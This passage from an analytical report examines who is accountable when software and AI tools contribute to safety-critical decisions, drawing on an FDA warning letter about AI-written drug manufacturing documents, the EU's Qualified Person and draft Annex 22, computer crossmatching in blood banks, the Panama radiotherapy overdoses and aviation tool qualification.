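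Having a person clear every document might not have prevented the violation that the owner blamed on the agent. The agent wrote no procedure for validation, and a reviewer can approve every well-written procedure she is given without noticing that one is missing. To notice, she needs her own list of what the law requires. FDA's other advice deals with this better. It told the company that, if it resumes production, it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and check the repairs before the company asks FDA to close the case.

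The AI agent's supplier does not have to explain anything in this process. FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner and removed text next to its references to the AI agents from the public version, under a code that agencies use for confidential business information. Another drug company using the same product therefore cannot learn from the letter that the product failed to bring up a basic requirement. In the letter, FDA says that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer and that the owner is responsible for the drugs whatever the contract provides. FDA did not explicitly apply this to software suppliers, but it likewise held Purolea's owner responsible.

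In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for ISPE, the industry's professional society, the consultant Hubmayr calls this the first FDA manufacturing letter to cite inappropriate use of AI. He concludes that a company cannot delegate human accountability to AI or let AI release a batch. The letter supports the first conclusion, but FDA did not discuss whether software may release a batch, because Purolea's agents wrote documents and nobody claimed that they had released anything.

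### How much of the trouble came from AI

Purolea's other problems were serious enough to have led to a warning letter even if the company had not used AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The company released its products without testing them for harmful microbes. It did not properly test its ingredients, including some at risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere, and its quality unit did not make sure that batch records were reviewed before release. Its products for shingles and herpes also lacked FDA approval.

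We therefore can't tell from this case how much harm the AI did. Without it, the company might have hired a consultant and learned about validation, copied procedures from the internet, or had no procedures at all. A company with an experienced quality unit could have used the same agents and corrected their drafts. FDA reported no injuries and did not identify any specification or procedure in which the agents had made a mistake. The lawyer Kalie Richardson went further than FDA when she told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the output was "completely inaccurate". Her other remark, that nobody at the company knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong, fits the letter better.

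Hubmayr attributes the case to automation bias. That may be part of the explanation, but the owner seems to have had no knowledge of her own to check the agent's documents against, so evidence about how competent reviewers behave has to come from other sources.

Another of the violations resembles the AI finding. Purolea accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which state the results of the supplier's own tests, without periodically verifying that those suppliers tested reliably. US rules that long predate AI agents allow a drug company to use such certificates if it does this verification and runs its own identity test. Purolea relied on both its suppliers and its AI agents without evidence that either was reliable.

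The Purolea case also has no accountability gap. The owner owed FDA an explanation, and she could have prevented the violation by reading the rules or paying someone who had. Her answer is what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer, and FDA could fairly reject it. A harder case would involve a trained reviewer with a hundred documents to approve by Friday, one of which contains a plausible error that she could not reasonably have found.

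### Europe's Qualified Person

The European Union assigns the release decision to an individual. Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, a Qualified Person, a specialist whose role EU law defines, must certify that it meets manufacturing standards and the terms of its marketing authorisation (the licence to sell the medicine). The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives detailed guidance. An uncertified batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site, so it stays off the market while certification is in doubt or delayed.

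The guidance requires this person to do less herself than the role suggests. Before she certifies, she must "personally ensure" three fairly formal things: that the manufacturing licence permits her to do so, that she has met any extra national requirements, and that a register records the certification. She is also responsible for 21 further points, but she may delegate these tasks to trained staff or third parties. The 21 points include almost everything that determines whether the medicine is safe, such as test results, supplier audits, investigations of anything that went wrong and the validated state of the processes.

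So the Qualified Person signs for much that she has not seen, as the brake engineer does. The difference is that the Commission, while accepting that she will have to rely on the company's quality system, says she should have continuing assurance that this reliance "is well founded". She must also know in detail the steps she takes responsibility for, and keep up her training on the product and the process. An inspector can therefore ask whether she signed and why she trusted the laboratory's software.

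The guidance describes delegation to people and organisations but not to software, although the quality system she relies on will contain a lot of software. If an AI tool summarised the investigations for her and left out a serious one, she would have no excuse under the guidance, because she has to ensure that staff have completed every investigation that bears on the batch. Her chance of finding the omission would depend on having access to the original files and time to check them.

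Where several factories contribute to one medicine, several Qualified Persons can share the responsibility, but only under a written document, agreed by all of them, that defines each one's part. The Commission wants inspectors to be able to find the people who certified a batch quickly if there is a defect or a recall. A written division of duties addresses the problem of the ten reviewers with undefined duties, which a list of names on a form does not. The company remains responsible too, since the holder of the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine over its lifetime. In Bovens's terms, Europe holds the organisation to account and also holds individuals to account for their defined contributions, while the US rule puts the duty on a unit and leaves the company to decide who signs.

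The European Parliament gave final approval to a new package of medicines laws in late 2026, according to *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Most of the new rules will apply only 24 months after the package enters into force. Until then, the existing directive, on which Annex 16 is based, remains in effect.

### The draft European rules on AI

Europe has started to write rules for AI in drug factories, while the United States has so far relied on its existing rules. The European draft, *Annex 22*, would be added to the EU's manufacturing guidelines. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspection authorities, worked on it with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The consultation ran from July to October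 2025.

The draft covers machine-learning models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that are static, meaning they stop learning before use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. It rules out generative AI and large language models for critical uses. Companies may use them in less critical work, with qualified staff responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose.

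Freezing the model addresses part of Matthias's worry about machines that change after testing, but determinism helps less. A deterministic program that misses a certain kind of crack will miss it every time, which makes the fault easier to reproduce but doesn't reveal it.

The European draft would probably have ruled out Purolea's agents. It seems to bar a language model from writing a master production record, because the record directly affects the quality of the drug, whereas FDA would allow this if the quality unit reviewed the result. A company might reply that a record written by a model has no direct effect until a person approves it. The European draft does not settle whether human approval makes a critical use non-critical, and much industry practice depends on the answer.

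For the models it allows, the draft treats human review and testing partly as substitutes. If a person makes the final decision with the model's help and the company has tested the model less, the company must describe the operator's responsibility in advance, keep records of the review, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review or test every output. So the company needs evidence that its reviewers catch errors, such as a record of how often they caught errors planted by a supervisor, rather than just a signature on each output.

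The draft also requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Under that rule, the brake factory would have had to measure how many cracks its human inspectors found before it installed its program. If the inspectors had missed many, the program would have had a low standard to meet. Other provisions require the company to keep test data away from the people who train the model, watch for changes in the data the model receives, and review the documentation even when a supplier built the model. With these records, a quality function could explain why it trusted a tool.

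Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why reviewing one output at a time can fail. A client of the consultant Sachin Bhandari, who wrote the article, used an AI tool to read reports of problems at its factories and propose how serious each one was. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the reviewers later compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had never rated an event at one packaging plant above medium, though some of those events should have counted as high risk. Its developers had trained it on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave a low or medium score when words such as "sterile" were missing.

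Bhandari does not name the client or give figures, so the story is only an illustration. It describes a harder case than Purolea's, because the approvers apparently knew their jobs and had real authority to object. None of them saw the pattern that revealed the fault. Afterwards the client required a formal assessment before anyone used the tool at a site whose data had not been used to train it. Whoever had allowed the tool to run at the packaging plant was best placed to prevent the errors.

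### What has happened to the draft

The ban on generative AI has been the most contested part. At a meeting early in 2026, EMA reported that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). Industry associations there asked for a more flexible approach that might allow language models in critical uses within a strong risk-based framework, and the regulators answered that they had no position on this yet. In April, EMA's Brendan Cuddy told a conference in Copenhagen that the agency had finished reviewing the comments, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. In many of the comments, respondents objected to banning particular technologies outright and wanted the rules to depend on how a technology is used and controlled.

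EMA then called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for expert presentations and a closed day for the group drafting the annex. It wanted to know whether guardrails, controls around a model that block or flag bad output, could make generative AI acceptable. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's web page for the workshop, lists questions including how much human oversight a company still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight is enough for accountability. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and what happens when the manufacturer does not control the guardrails.

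EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) allots 35 minutes of the open day to a presentation on human oversight and accountability, followed by 20 minutes of questions. Every topic had a lead speaker from an industry or professional association. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and its own drafters met separately the next day, so this does not mean that industry decided the outcome. Neither the agenda nor EMA's list of invited groups includes patients, who would bear the consequences of a bad batch.

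The annex's timetable has slipped. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that EMA's inspectors' group planned, in its work plan for 2026 to 2028, to send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI gave early 2027 as the expected publication date. Bhandari's article, from early November, still describes the annex as a consultation draft. Drug companies in Europe therefore still work under the older general rules on computer systems, and the ban on generative AI in critical uses remains a proposal.

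If the final text drops the ban but keeps the draft's other requirements, a company might still struggle to justify letting a language model decide. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that these requirements also fit language models badly. A company cannot prove that its test data were not used to train a model if it does not know what the training data were. A model may generate the explanation for its decision after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

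### Where software replaced a laboratory test

Blood banks went further than drug factories, with much simpler software. Before a transfusion, a laboratory must make sure the patient's blood will not attack the donor's red cells. The most dangerous mismatch is between ABO blood groups. A group O patient has antibodies against A and B cells, so a bag of group A blood could kill her. In the traditional final check, called the crossmatch, the laboratory mixes the patient's plasma with cells from the bag, spins the mixture in a centrifuge and looks for clumps.

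In a computer crossmatch, a program compares the recorded blood groups of the patient and the bag, without any mixing of blood samples, and either allows the release or blocks it with a warning. US rules require blood banks to have procedures that would demonstrate an incompatibility but do not require a physical test, and FDA issued guidance in 2011 on how to meet the rules by computer. The blood bank must validate the system on site, determine the patient's group twice and confirm the group of the donated blood. It uses the method only for patients with no significant unexpected antibodies, now or in their records, and does a full laboratory crossmatch for other patients.

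FDA can accept this because the program's central task is small enough to test completely. Four possible patient groups and four possible donor groups make 16 combinations, of which nine are compatible for red cells and seven are not. A laboratory can try all 16 and confirm that the program blocks the right seven. The program's rules come from a century of blood-group science rather than from training examples. Nobody can completely test an AI agent that writes specifications, because there is no full list of the documents it might produce or the mistakes it might make in them.

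The blood bank still answers for everything the 16 combinations leave out. If a nurse draws blood from the wrong patient, both tests on that tube can give the same wrong blood group, and the program will pass a fatal bag. The traditional crossmatch would have missed this too, since the technologist would have used plasma from the same tube. Many hospitals therefore want a second sample, drawn separately, before they trust the patient's recorded group. The blood bank also has to make sure staff enter the right data, retest the system after an update and have a manual method ready when the computer is down.

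If a patient dies from a transfusion reaction, federal rules require the facility that performed the compatibility tests to notify FDA as soon as possible and to send a written report of its investigation within seven days. Using software for the tests does not change this duty. The facility's staff could not explain the death by blaming the program, but they could produce the validation records, the two blood-group results and the log of who drew the samples. The supplier would also have to answer, because FDA regulates blood bank software as a medical device and can question its maker directly. FDA did not use this power over the maker of Purolea's AI agent, and may not have had it.

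## Radiotherapy in Panama: wrong doses from a planning program, 2000–2001

Between August 2000 and March 2001, the National Oncology Institute in Panama City, the country's only public radiotherapy centre, gave 28 cancer patients far more radiation than their doctors had prescribed, and most of them died. The institute had not checked the doses that its planning program calculated. A blood bank can test its crossmatch program on all 16 combinations of blood groups, but a radiotherapy planning program calculates doses from shapes that its users draw. Nobody can test every possible shape in advance, so the hospital has to check the results some other way.

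Panama asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to send experts. The IAEA's report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), reconstructs the technical error. The medical physicist Cari Borrás led the dose calculations for the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) and followed the patients and the court cases for several more years. The later figures come from Borrás's *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006).

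### Five blocks in a program built for four

In radiotherapy, staff aim beams at a tumour from several directions so that they overlap there. They place metal blocks in each beam to shield healthy tissue such as the bowel. A medical physicist traces the outline of every block on an electronic tablet. The planning program then maps how the dose will spread through the body and calculates how long each beam must stay on. The Institute's program came from Multidata Systems International, a small company in St. Louis, Missouri. The program accepted at most four blocks per beam when it drew a dose map.

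One oncologist wanted a fifth block to protect the scar in some women who had had a hysterectomy, and wanted dose maps for these patients too. At first the physicists entered all but the smallest block into the program and used all five in the treatment. The program's calculation included some scattered radiation that the fifth block prevented, so the patients received a dose a few per cent too low. The physicists understood this and accepted it as a stopgap.

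In August 2000, staff found that the program would accept several blocks traced as one. The physicist traced the inner edges of all the blocks in one loop around the field, then the outer edges in a second loop. This was quicker than tracing each block separately, so they began using it even for pelvic patients who had only four blocks.

The program calculated a nearly correct treatment time if the two loops were traced in opposite directions, but about twice the correct time if they were traced in the same direction. The IAEA team reproduced the error with four blocks in the corners of a beam, which should hardly change the dose along its centre. With both loops in the same direction, the program calculated about half the correct dose at a depth of 10 centimetres and lengthened the treatment to compensate. The team got the same error with a single small block in one corner, so the fifth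 block had prompted the shortcut but did not cause the wrong times.

J. Francisco Aguirre, one of three experts from the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston who examined the case, explained the fault to the journalist John McCormick. He said that a program has to be told which areas are holes and which are solid, and that crossing lines can "fool the computer" about this (McCormick, 2004, *Can Software Kill?*).

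The program gave the physicists no warning on the screen, and the diagram it drew of the blocks looked correct. Olivia Saldaña, the physicist who worked out the shortcut, told McCormick that she thought she was "home free". The diagram confirmed that the program had stored the right outlines, but it couldn't show whether the calculation had used them correctly.

The wrong dose map looked different from the right one. Borrás prints both maps for one patient side by side, with treatment times of 1.01 and 0.50 minutes, and thinks the physicists would have found the problem sooner if they had noticed the odd shape. But the IAEA team found that the difference was less obvious once several beams overlapped, as they did for all these patients.

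The physicists never wrote the shortcut down, so they did not all trace the blocks the same way, and a patient's dose depended on which way the physicist happened to trace them. PAHO found 56 patients whose blocks the physicists had entered as a single shape. For half of them the loops ran in opposite directions, and the dose was on average 6 per cent too high. For the other half the loops ran in the same direction, and the dose was on average 65 per cent too high and in the worst case slightly more than double what was intended.

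### Two signatures and no calculation

At the Institute, one physicist copied the treatment times from the computer printout into the patient's chart, a second compared the two, and both signed. This check could catch a copying mistake but not a mistake in the printout, because both physicists relied on the printout.

The Institute could have properly checked the new method in either of two ways, but nobody there did. A physicist can use published tables to calculate the dose at one point by hand from the beam size, tumour depth, machine strength and treatment time. PAHO's physicists did this in spring 2001 from copies of the charts. Staff can also irradiate a tank of water, known as a phantom, for the planned time and measure the dose inside it.

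In one patient's case, a second calculation repeated the first one's error. He began treatment at the Institute in November 2000, stopped after six sessions because of intestinal trouble, and finished at a private clinic. A physicist who worked at both places calculated his new treatment time from the Institute's figure, adjusting only for the different strength of the two machines. The IAEA team had counted only the sessions at the Institute, so it recorded a low total dose. According to Borrás, the patient received 93 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) when his doctor had prescribed 65.

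Outside auditors missed the problem as well. In a 1999 IAEA audit, they compared the program's results with hand calculations and with measurements in water, using up to two blocks, and found them accurate to within 2 per cent. In February 2001, while the overdoses were under way, auditors tested the program again with one block and again found it accurate. Nobody told them about the new way of tracing, and no written procedure described it. Their tests showed only that the program was reliable when used in the ways they had tried.

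### Discovery and toll

In November 2000 the oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists checked the charts but assumed the program's treatment times were correct, and found nothing wrong. Some bowel trouble is normal in pelvic radiotherapy, which made the symptoms easier to dismiss. More patients fell ill in December. On 2 March 2001, Saldaña was planning treatment for two patients with similar tumour depths and beam sizes when she noticed that their treatment times differed greatly. Measurements in water then confirmed the error.

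By the IAEA mission at the end of May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. Borrás counts 17 deaths by May 2002, 21 by June 2004 and 23 by September 2005. She attributes at least 18 of the 23 to radiation, mostly from damage to the rectum. Some of the others may have died of their cancer. The five survivors were still under the Institute's care, and doctors expected them to develop further complications.

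### The physicists in court

The IAEA stated in an editorial note that its report does not address anyone's responsibility, legal or otherwise. Accident investigators often take this position, partly because witnesses speak more freely to people who will not punish them. By Bovens's definition, the IAEA team was not a full forum, because it could ask questions but nobody faced consequences from it. That left Panama's prosecutors to judge individuals.

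The Institute's three physicists went on trial for second-degree murder on 18 May 2004. In November the court acquitted one and sentenced the other two, including Saldaña, to four years in prison each. Baseline, an American trade magazine that relied on the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa, describes the offence as involuntary manslaughter and says it concerned 12 patients. Borrás, who was in touch with the Institute throughout, says the professional ban was seven years, while Baseline says it was at least four. Both physicists appealed. The appeals were still undecided when Borrás's account ends in 2006, so these sentences may not be the final outcome.

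Before the trial, the prosecutor told McCormick that the physicists could be held responsible for "introducing changes into the software". They had changed only the way they entered data, not the program. By the verdict, the argument was that they had changed the treatment procedure without authorisation, which is a fairer description. But the Institute had no procedure for authorising such a change. The IAEA found no written rules that required anyone to approve, test or document a new method before using it.

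The case against them is still serious. Multidata's manual told users to verify results independently, and the physicists admitted that they did not always do so. The experts from Houston, however, called the event unforeseeable and commended the staff for finding the cause quickly once they discovered the problem. Saldaña said that two of the Institute's five physicists had left by 2000 and that the remaining three did the work of five, sometimes in 16-hour days. La Prensa reported that the three defendants were among only four people in Panama qualified to do this work. The country needed them so badly that two kept treating patients while awaiting trial.

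### The doctors, the hospital and the regulator

Prosecutors charged neither the Institute nor its five oncologists. Borrás finds this hard to reconcile with the international safety standards and the EU law of the time, which made the doctor who prescribes or delivers radiation responsible for it. In practice, she writes, courts try the physicists because the errors concern doses. The oncologists could reasonably rely on a physicist for the length of a treatment, but interpreting the patients' symptoms was their job, and to their credit they asked for a review.

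The Institute's managers had been warned. In 1997 staff wrote in a report requested by the Ministry of Health that patients might receive overdoses through human error unless conditions improved. The staff also asked the hospital to have Multidata maintain the program. According to the distributor, the hospital never bought a maintenance contract for it, although it had one for the radiation machine. The managers ran a single cobalt machine from six in the morning until nine at night, often with no oncologist present in the evening. The Ministry of Health, not the managers, had decided to leave the beam treatments at the old site when the Institute's other services moved, so follow-up took place in one building while the dose records stayed in another.

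The hospital was slow to report the error after the physicists found it. The director learned of it in mid-March 2001, and the ministry asked PAHO for help on 24 March, but the Institute did not notify the radiation regulator until 14 May. The director still held his post in early 2004. After the accident, the Institute moved its radiotherapy into a new building and acquired three modern machines, with the help of a donation from Taiwan. A new safety committee, chaired by the director, began meeting weekly.

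The regulator was the Department of Radiological Health, a unit of the social security agency that acted for the ministry. It had three people working full time on regulatory control for the whole country. The Institute had applied for a licence in 1997 and still had none, because it had not supplied the documents the department kept asking for, including its quality assurance manual. In October 2000, two months after the physicists had begun using the shortcut, the department started disciplinary proceedings against the Institute for ignoring its instructions, but treatment continued. The prosecutor later told McCormick that if the government had closed the radiotherapy department, 90 per cent of Panama's cancer patients would have died. He was probably exaggerating, but the Institute was the only public hospital of its kind, and the regulator had lost most of its power over it because it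 couldn't close it.

Borrás reports no penalty for the regulator. The regulator itself investigated the accident and then set stricter rules for quality assurance and training at the Institute. It was therefore also examining the results of its own supervision, which is an awkward position for an investigator.

### Multidata's defence

Mick Conley, Multidata's general business manager, told McCormick that the program had calculated the correct dose from what the physicists had entered, and that they would have seen the unexpected result if they had checked. The manual supported his point about checking, since it described the program as a "decision support system" and made the user responsible for validating any result before using it in treatment.

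The first half of this defence is weak. Physicists who traced the same blocks in two ways got the same diagram but very different treatment times. The manual did not explain how to trace a block, and it stated that the calculation was symmetric whether an outline ran clockwise or counter-clockwise. That statement was about a single outline, but a physicist who had read it had some reason to think direction made no difference.

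The second half is stronger, since a hand calculation would have exposed the error. A company can fairly ask its customers to check for faults it does not know about, but FDA inspectors concluded that Multidata had known of this failure since at least September 1992, the year before the Institute installed the program. FDA regulates planning software as a medical device and had sent the inspectors to the company after the accident. They found at least six complaints about wrong calculations with certain kinds of block. Aguirre remembered seeing a physicist in the United States cause a similar error about ten years earlier. Conley disputed FDA's findings and said the company had corrected the problems it found.

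In a public statement, FDA listed three factors that contributed to the overdoses, without ranking them: the Institute's failure to verify its plans, how its staff entered the blocks, and how the program interpreted them.

FDA also bears some responsibility. Its inspectors visited Multidata in 1993, 1995 and 1998 and each time found poor specifications, incomplete testing and neglected complaints. In 1997, after the first two inspections, the agency cleared the company's planning software for sale after reviewing paperwork, by a route meant for products similar to those already on the market. It sent a warning letter in 1998, which Multidata never answered. In May 2003 the company signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, which stopped it from making or selling radiotherapy software in the United States. It could still export, so the strongest measure anyone took against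 the maker did not protect patients in countries like Panama.

The company sent users a warning in June 2001 and a fuller one with diagrams in August. That autumn it supplied a correction that made the program reject invalid shapes. This check would have prevented the accident.

The families sued Multidata in Panama and in Missouri. A Panamanian judge dismissed their case in April 2003 because they had also filed in the United States. A judge in Missouri dismissed the Missouri case in January 2004 because he thought it belonged in Panama, where the hospital could be brought in. Neither court decided whether the program was defective. Borrás thought the families were then free to sue again in Panama, but a former judge of Panama's Supreme Court told McCormick that awards there tend to be low. Cases could also take 10 or 15 years. Winning in the United States might not have brought the families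 much money either, because McCormick estimated the possible damages at 14 to 28 million dollars and Multidata had annual sales of about 2 million.

Patients elsewhere did better by claiming against the hospital's owner. At a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent, England, staff misunderstood a planning system and gave more than a thousand patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1990. Borrás reports that 80 of those whose cancer came back sued the health authority and won two million pounds in total. After a physicist in Costa Rica miscalibrated a machine in 1996, the country's Supreme Court upheld his prison sentence but also allowed patients to seek more compensation from the public agency that ran the hospital.

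### Who could have prevented the deaths

The physicists could have caught the error most easily. They had the training, tables and patient data to check each treatment time by hand, and doing so would have revealed the doubled times before treatment began. Because they had real power to prevent the harm, they do not completely fit Elish's "moral crumple zone".

A single test of the shortcut in August 2000 might not have been enough. If the physicist who ran the test had happened to trace the second loop in the opposite direction, the program would have passed, and the Institute would have adopted the method with more confidence. The IAEA recommended a manual check for each patient before the first treatment, and measurements in water for plans too complicated to calculate by hand. A check on every patient would have worked whichever way the physicists traced the loops.

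Only the managers could require such checks and find the staff time for them. When the Institute stopped using the program in June 2001 and calculated every treatment by hand, it could treat only 60 to 70 patients a day, down from about 100. The head of its radiotherapy unit later said that some people died while waiting for treatment that year. Checking one point of a computer's plan takes less work than doing without the computer, so it would have slowed treatment less. But in a hospital with a waiting list, even a short check takes time from other patients' treatment. The managers should have decided openly, with the ministry that funded them, whether to spend that time on checks, instead of leaving the choice by default to tired physicists.

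Multidata had the earliest chance to prevent the wrong doses, and a fix from it could have reached the most users. If it had changed the program to reject invalid shapes when it first learned of the fault, the copy in Panama would probably have rejected them from the start. A repair made after 1993 might never have reached the Institute, because the Institute had no maintenance contract and Multidata says it did not know its software was still in use there.

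The oncologists could have spared some of the patients the wrong dose. The IAEA's dose records show that at least eight of the 28 were treated in December 2000 or later, after the first complaints. If the November review had included one recalculated dose, those eight would have received the right treatment.

Several people and organisations could have prevented the accident and could have explained afterwards why they did not, so the case does not meet this report's definition of an accountability gap. However, no court or regulator questioned all of them. The criminal court dealt only with the physicists, FDA dealt with Multidata's sales in the United States, and no civil court heard the families' evidence. The managers, who decided how much time there was for checking, never had to justify that decision in court.

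### What would apply now

Regulators quickly drew the lesson about checking. In June 2001 FDA advised hospitals to verify treatment plans independently, for example by calculating the dose manually or measuring it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the medical use of radioactive sources, warned its licensees in *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001). It had found earlier American errors caused by planning software in its own records. In one program, pressing the enter key twice doubled a setting. The notice reminded hospitals of their existing duty to make sure that doses matched the doctor's written instructions, but it added no new requirement.

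Most modern machines shape the beam with dozens of thin metal leaves that move during treatment, and few physicists could calculate such a plan by hand. Hospitals typically recalculate the dose with a second program, measure it, or do both. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine published guidance on second calculations in 2011 for simpler treatments and in 2021 for those in which the leaves vary the beam's intensity. A second program is a weaker check if it uses the first one's description of the machine, because it can then repeat the first one's error, as the physicist at the private clinic did.

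A second calculation works just as well when AI has drawn up the plan, because the dose from a given set of beams does not depend on who or what chose them. It would also catch a treatment time that an AI tool had doubled. But AI tools also outline the tumour and the organs around it, and if the outline misses part of the tumour, both programs will calculate the dose correctly for beams aimed at the wrong place. Only someone who looks at the scan can find that mistake. In 2023 NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, accepted AI tools for outlining on condition that a professional reviews the result. In 2024 European and American radiotherapy societies published a joint guideline on developing, validating and reporting AI models in their field. The safety of an outline still depends heavily on one reviewer's attention, which was also scarce in Panama.

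The families would have a better claim if the accident happened in the European Union and the 2024 product liability directive covered the program. A cancer patient is in a stronger position under the directive than the driver in the brake example, because the hospital uses the program directly for her treatment and a wrong result injures her.

Because liability under the directive is strict, the main dispute would be over whether the program was defective. Courts would consider its instructions and how people could be expected to use it. A missing warning and a vague manual would both count against the maker, and so might a regulator's finding that it had ignored complaints. The maker could not rely on the disclaimer in its manual, since the directive does not let it exclude liability to an injured person by contract. The hospital's failure to check would not reduce what the maker owed her,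 although the maker might try to recover part of the money from the hospital. If the maker was based outside the EU, as Multidata was, she could claim against the importer.

The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, but EU medical device law requires them to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. With a firm of fewer than 15 employees, whether 28 families received any compensation could depend on that cover.

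## Aircraft software: when a tool's result may stand unchecked

The manual for Panama's planning program told physicists to verify results independently, and the Institute had no rule for when they could stop. Under aviation's rule, a company that writes flight software may leave a tool's results unchecked if it first gathers evidence that the tool is reliable enough for that particular use. The industry calls this process tool qualification.

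The rule comes from DO-178C, the standard that most companies follow when they write software for civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, issued it in December 2011, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued an equivalent text, ED-12C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as one way to comply with the law. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a company that prefers another way must show that it is equally safe and get the agency's approval.

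Each piece of flight software has a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. Failure could be catastrophic at Level A and would not affect safety at Level E. For each level, DO-178C lists objectives the company must meet, such as that the source code follows the company's coding rules or that the test procedures are correct. The company keeps a record for each objective, which the authority counts towards approval of the aircraft.

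### Checking the output or qualifying the tool

A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, explains that a company does not have to qualify a tool if it claims no credit for the tool's work or if someone verifies the output independently. A compiler, for example, turns source code into the machine code that runs on the aircraft and could easily introduce an error, but companies normally use compilers without qualifying them because they test the machine code afterwards.

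The user group wrote the paper after drone developers complained that qualification kept them from using helpful tools. Its members replied that the process is less daunting than it looks, so the paper gives more weight to the easy cases.

DO-178C sorts tools by what could happen if their mistakes went unnoticed. Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error into the flight software, such as a code generator, which turns an engineer's diagrams into source code. Criterion 3 covers tools that could miss an error but not insert one, such as a program that searches source code for breaches of the coding rules.

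Criteria 2 and 3 both cover tools that could only miss an error, but criterion 2 applies when the company also uses the result to skip a further step. Suppose an analysis program searches the code for possible divisions by zero. If the company uses it only to replace that part of the code review, criterion 3 applies. If the company also drops the tests that feed zeros into the software because the program found nothing, criterion 2 applies. The consultant Frédéric Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that DO-178C relies on successive checks so that one can catch what another missed, and that a company that drops one of them therefore needs more confidence in the tool.

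The criterion and the software level together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

| If the tool is wrong, it could | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insert an error into the flight software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| miss an error, and the company also skips other work because of its result (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
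| miss an error (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, defines the evidence for each level. According to the user group, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. Pothon estimates that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the flight software. At TQL-4, somebody has to describe everything the tool does, give some detail of its internal structure and verify that the tool matches the description. TQL-5 doesn't require anyone to examine how the tool was built.

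A company can also qualify a tool at a low level and claim more for it later. Pothon describes a company that qualifies a tool at TQL-5, keeps records of its use, and finds that a later manual check has never caught anything. The company could then propose to drop that check and qualify the tool at TQL-4, with its service history as part of the evidence. This is reasonable if the code contained many errors for the manual check to find. If it contained few, a clean record is weak evidence about both the tool and the check.

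### A coverage checker for Level A software

Tests show that software works in the cases tried. For Level A software, DO-178C also requires evidence that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. Engineers must show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage.

Suppose the software opens the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft to brake after landing, if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right main wheels carry weight. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough:

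| Test | Pilot has armed spoilers | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | open |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | open |
| 3 | yes | no | no | closed |
| 4 | no | yes | no | closed |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the left wheels, tests 2 and 3 only in the right wheels, and tests 1 and 4 only in the arming. Suppose a programmer made the software read the right wheel sensor from the wrong place in memory, so that it always receives "no". Tests 1, 3 and 4 still pass, and only test 2 fails. If the test team forgot test 2, the coverage check should show that no test has demonstrated the effect of the right wheels, and somebody will write the missing test. If the coverage tool wrongly marks the decision as complete, the fault may stay in the aircraft until a pilot lands on the right wheels first.

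Coverage tools typically add small probes to a test copy of the software, record the value of each condition while the tests run, and work out which conditions the tests have shown to have an effect. The company can treat the result in two ways.

If an engineer reviews the output by hand, the tool needs no qualification. But the user group adds the condition that the review must confirm the activity the tool automates. The engineer has to work out from the source code and the test inputs whether the tests form the pairs in the table, not just check that the tool's report marks every decision as complete. The tool's own recordings would not be enough, since a faulty probe would mislead her as well. In Panama, the second physicist compared the chart with the printout and missed the error for a similar reason.

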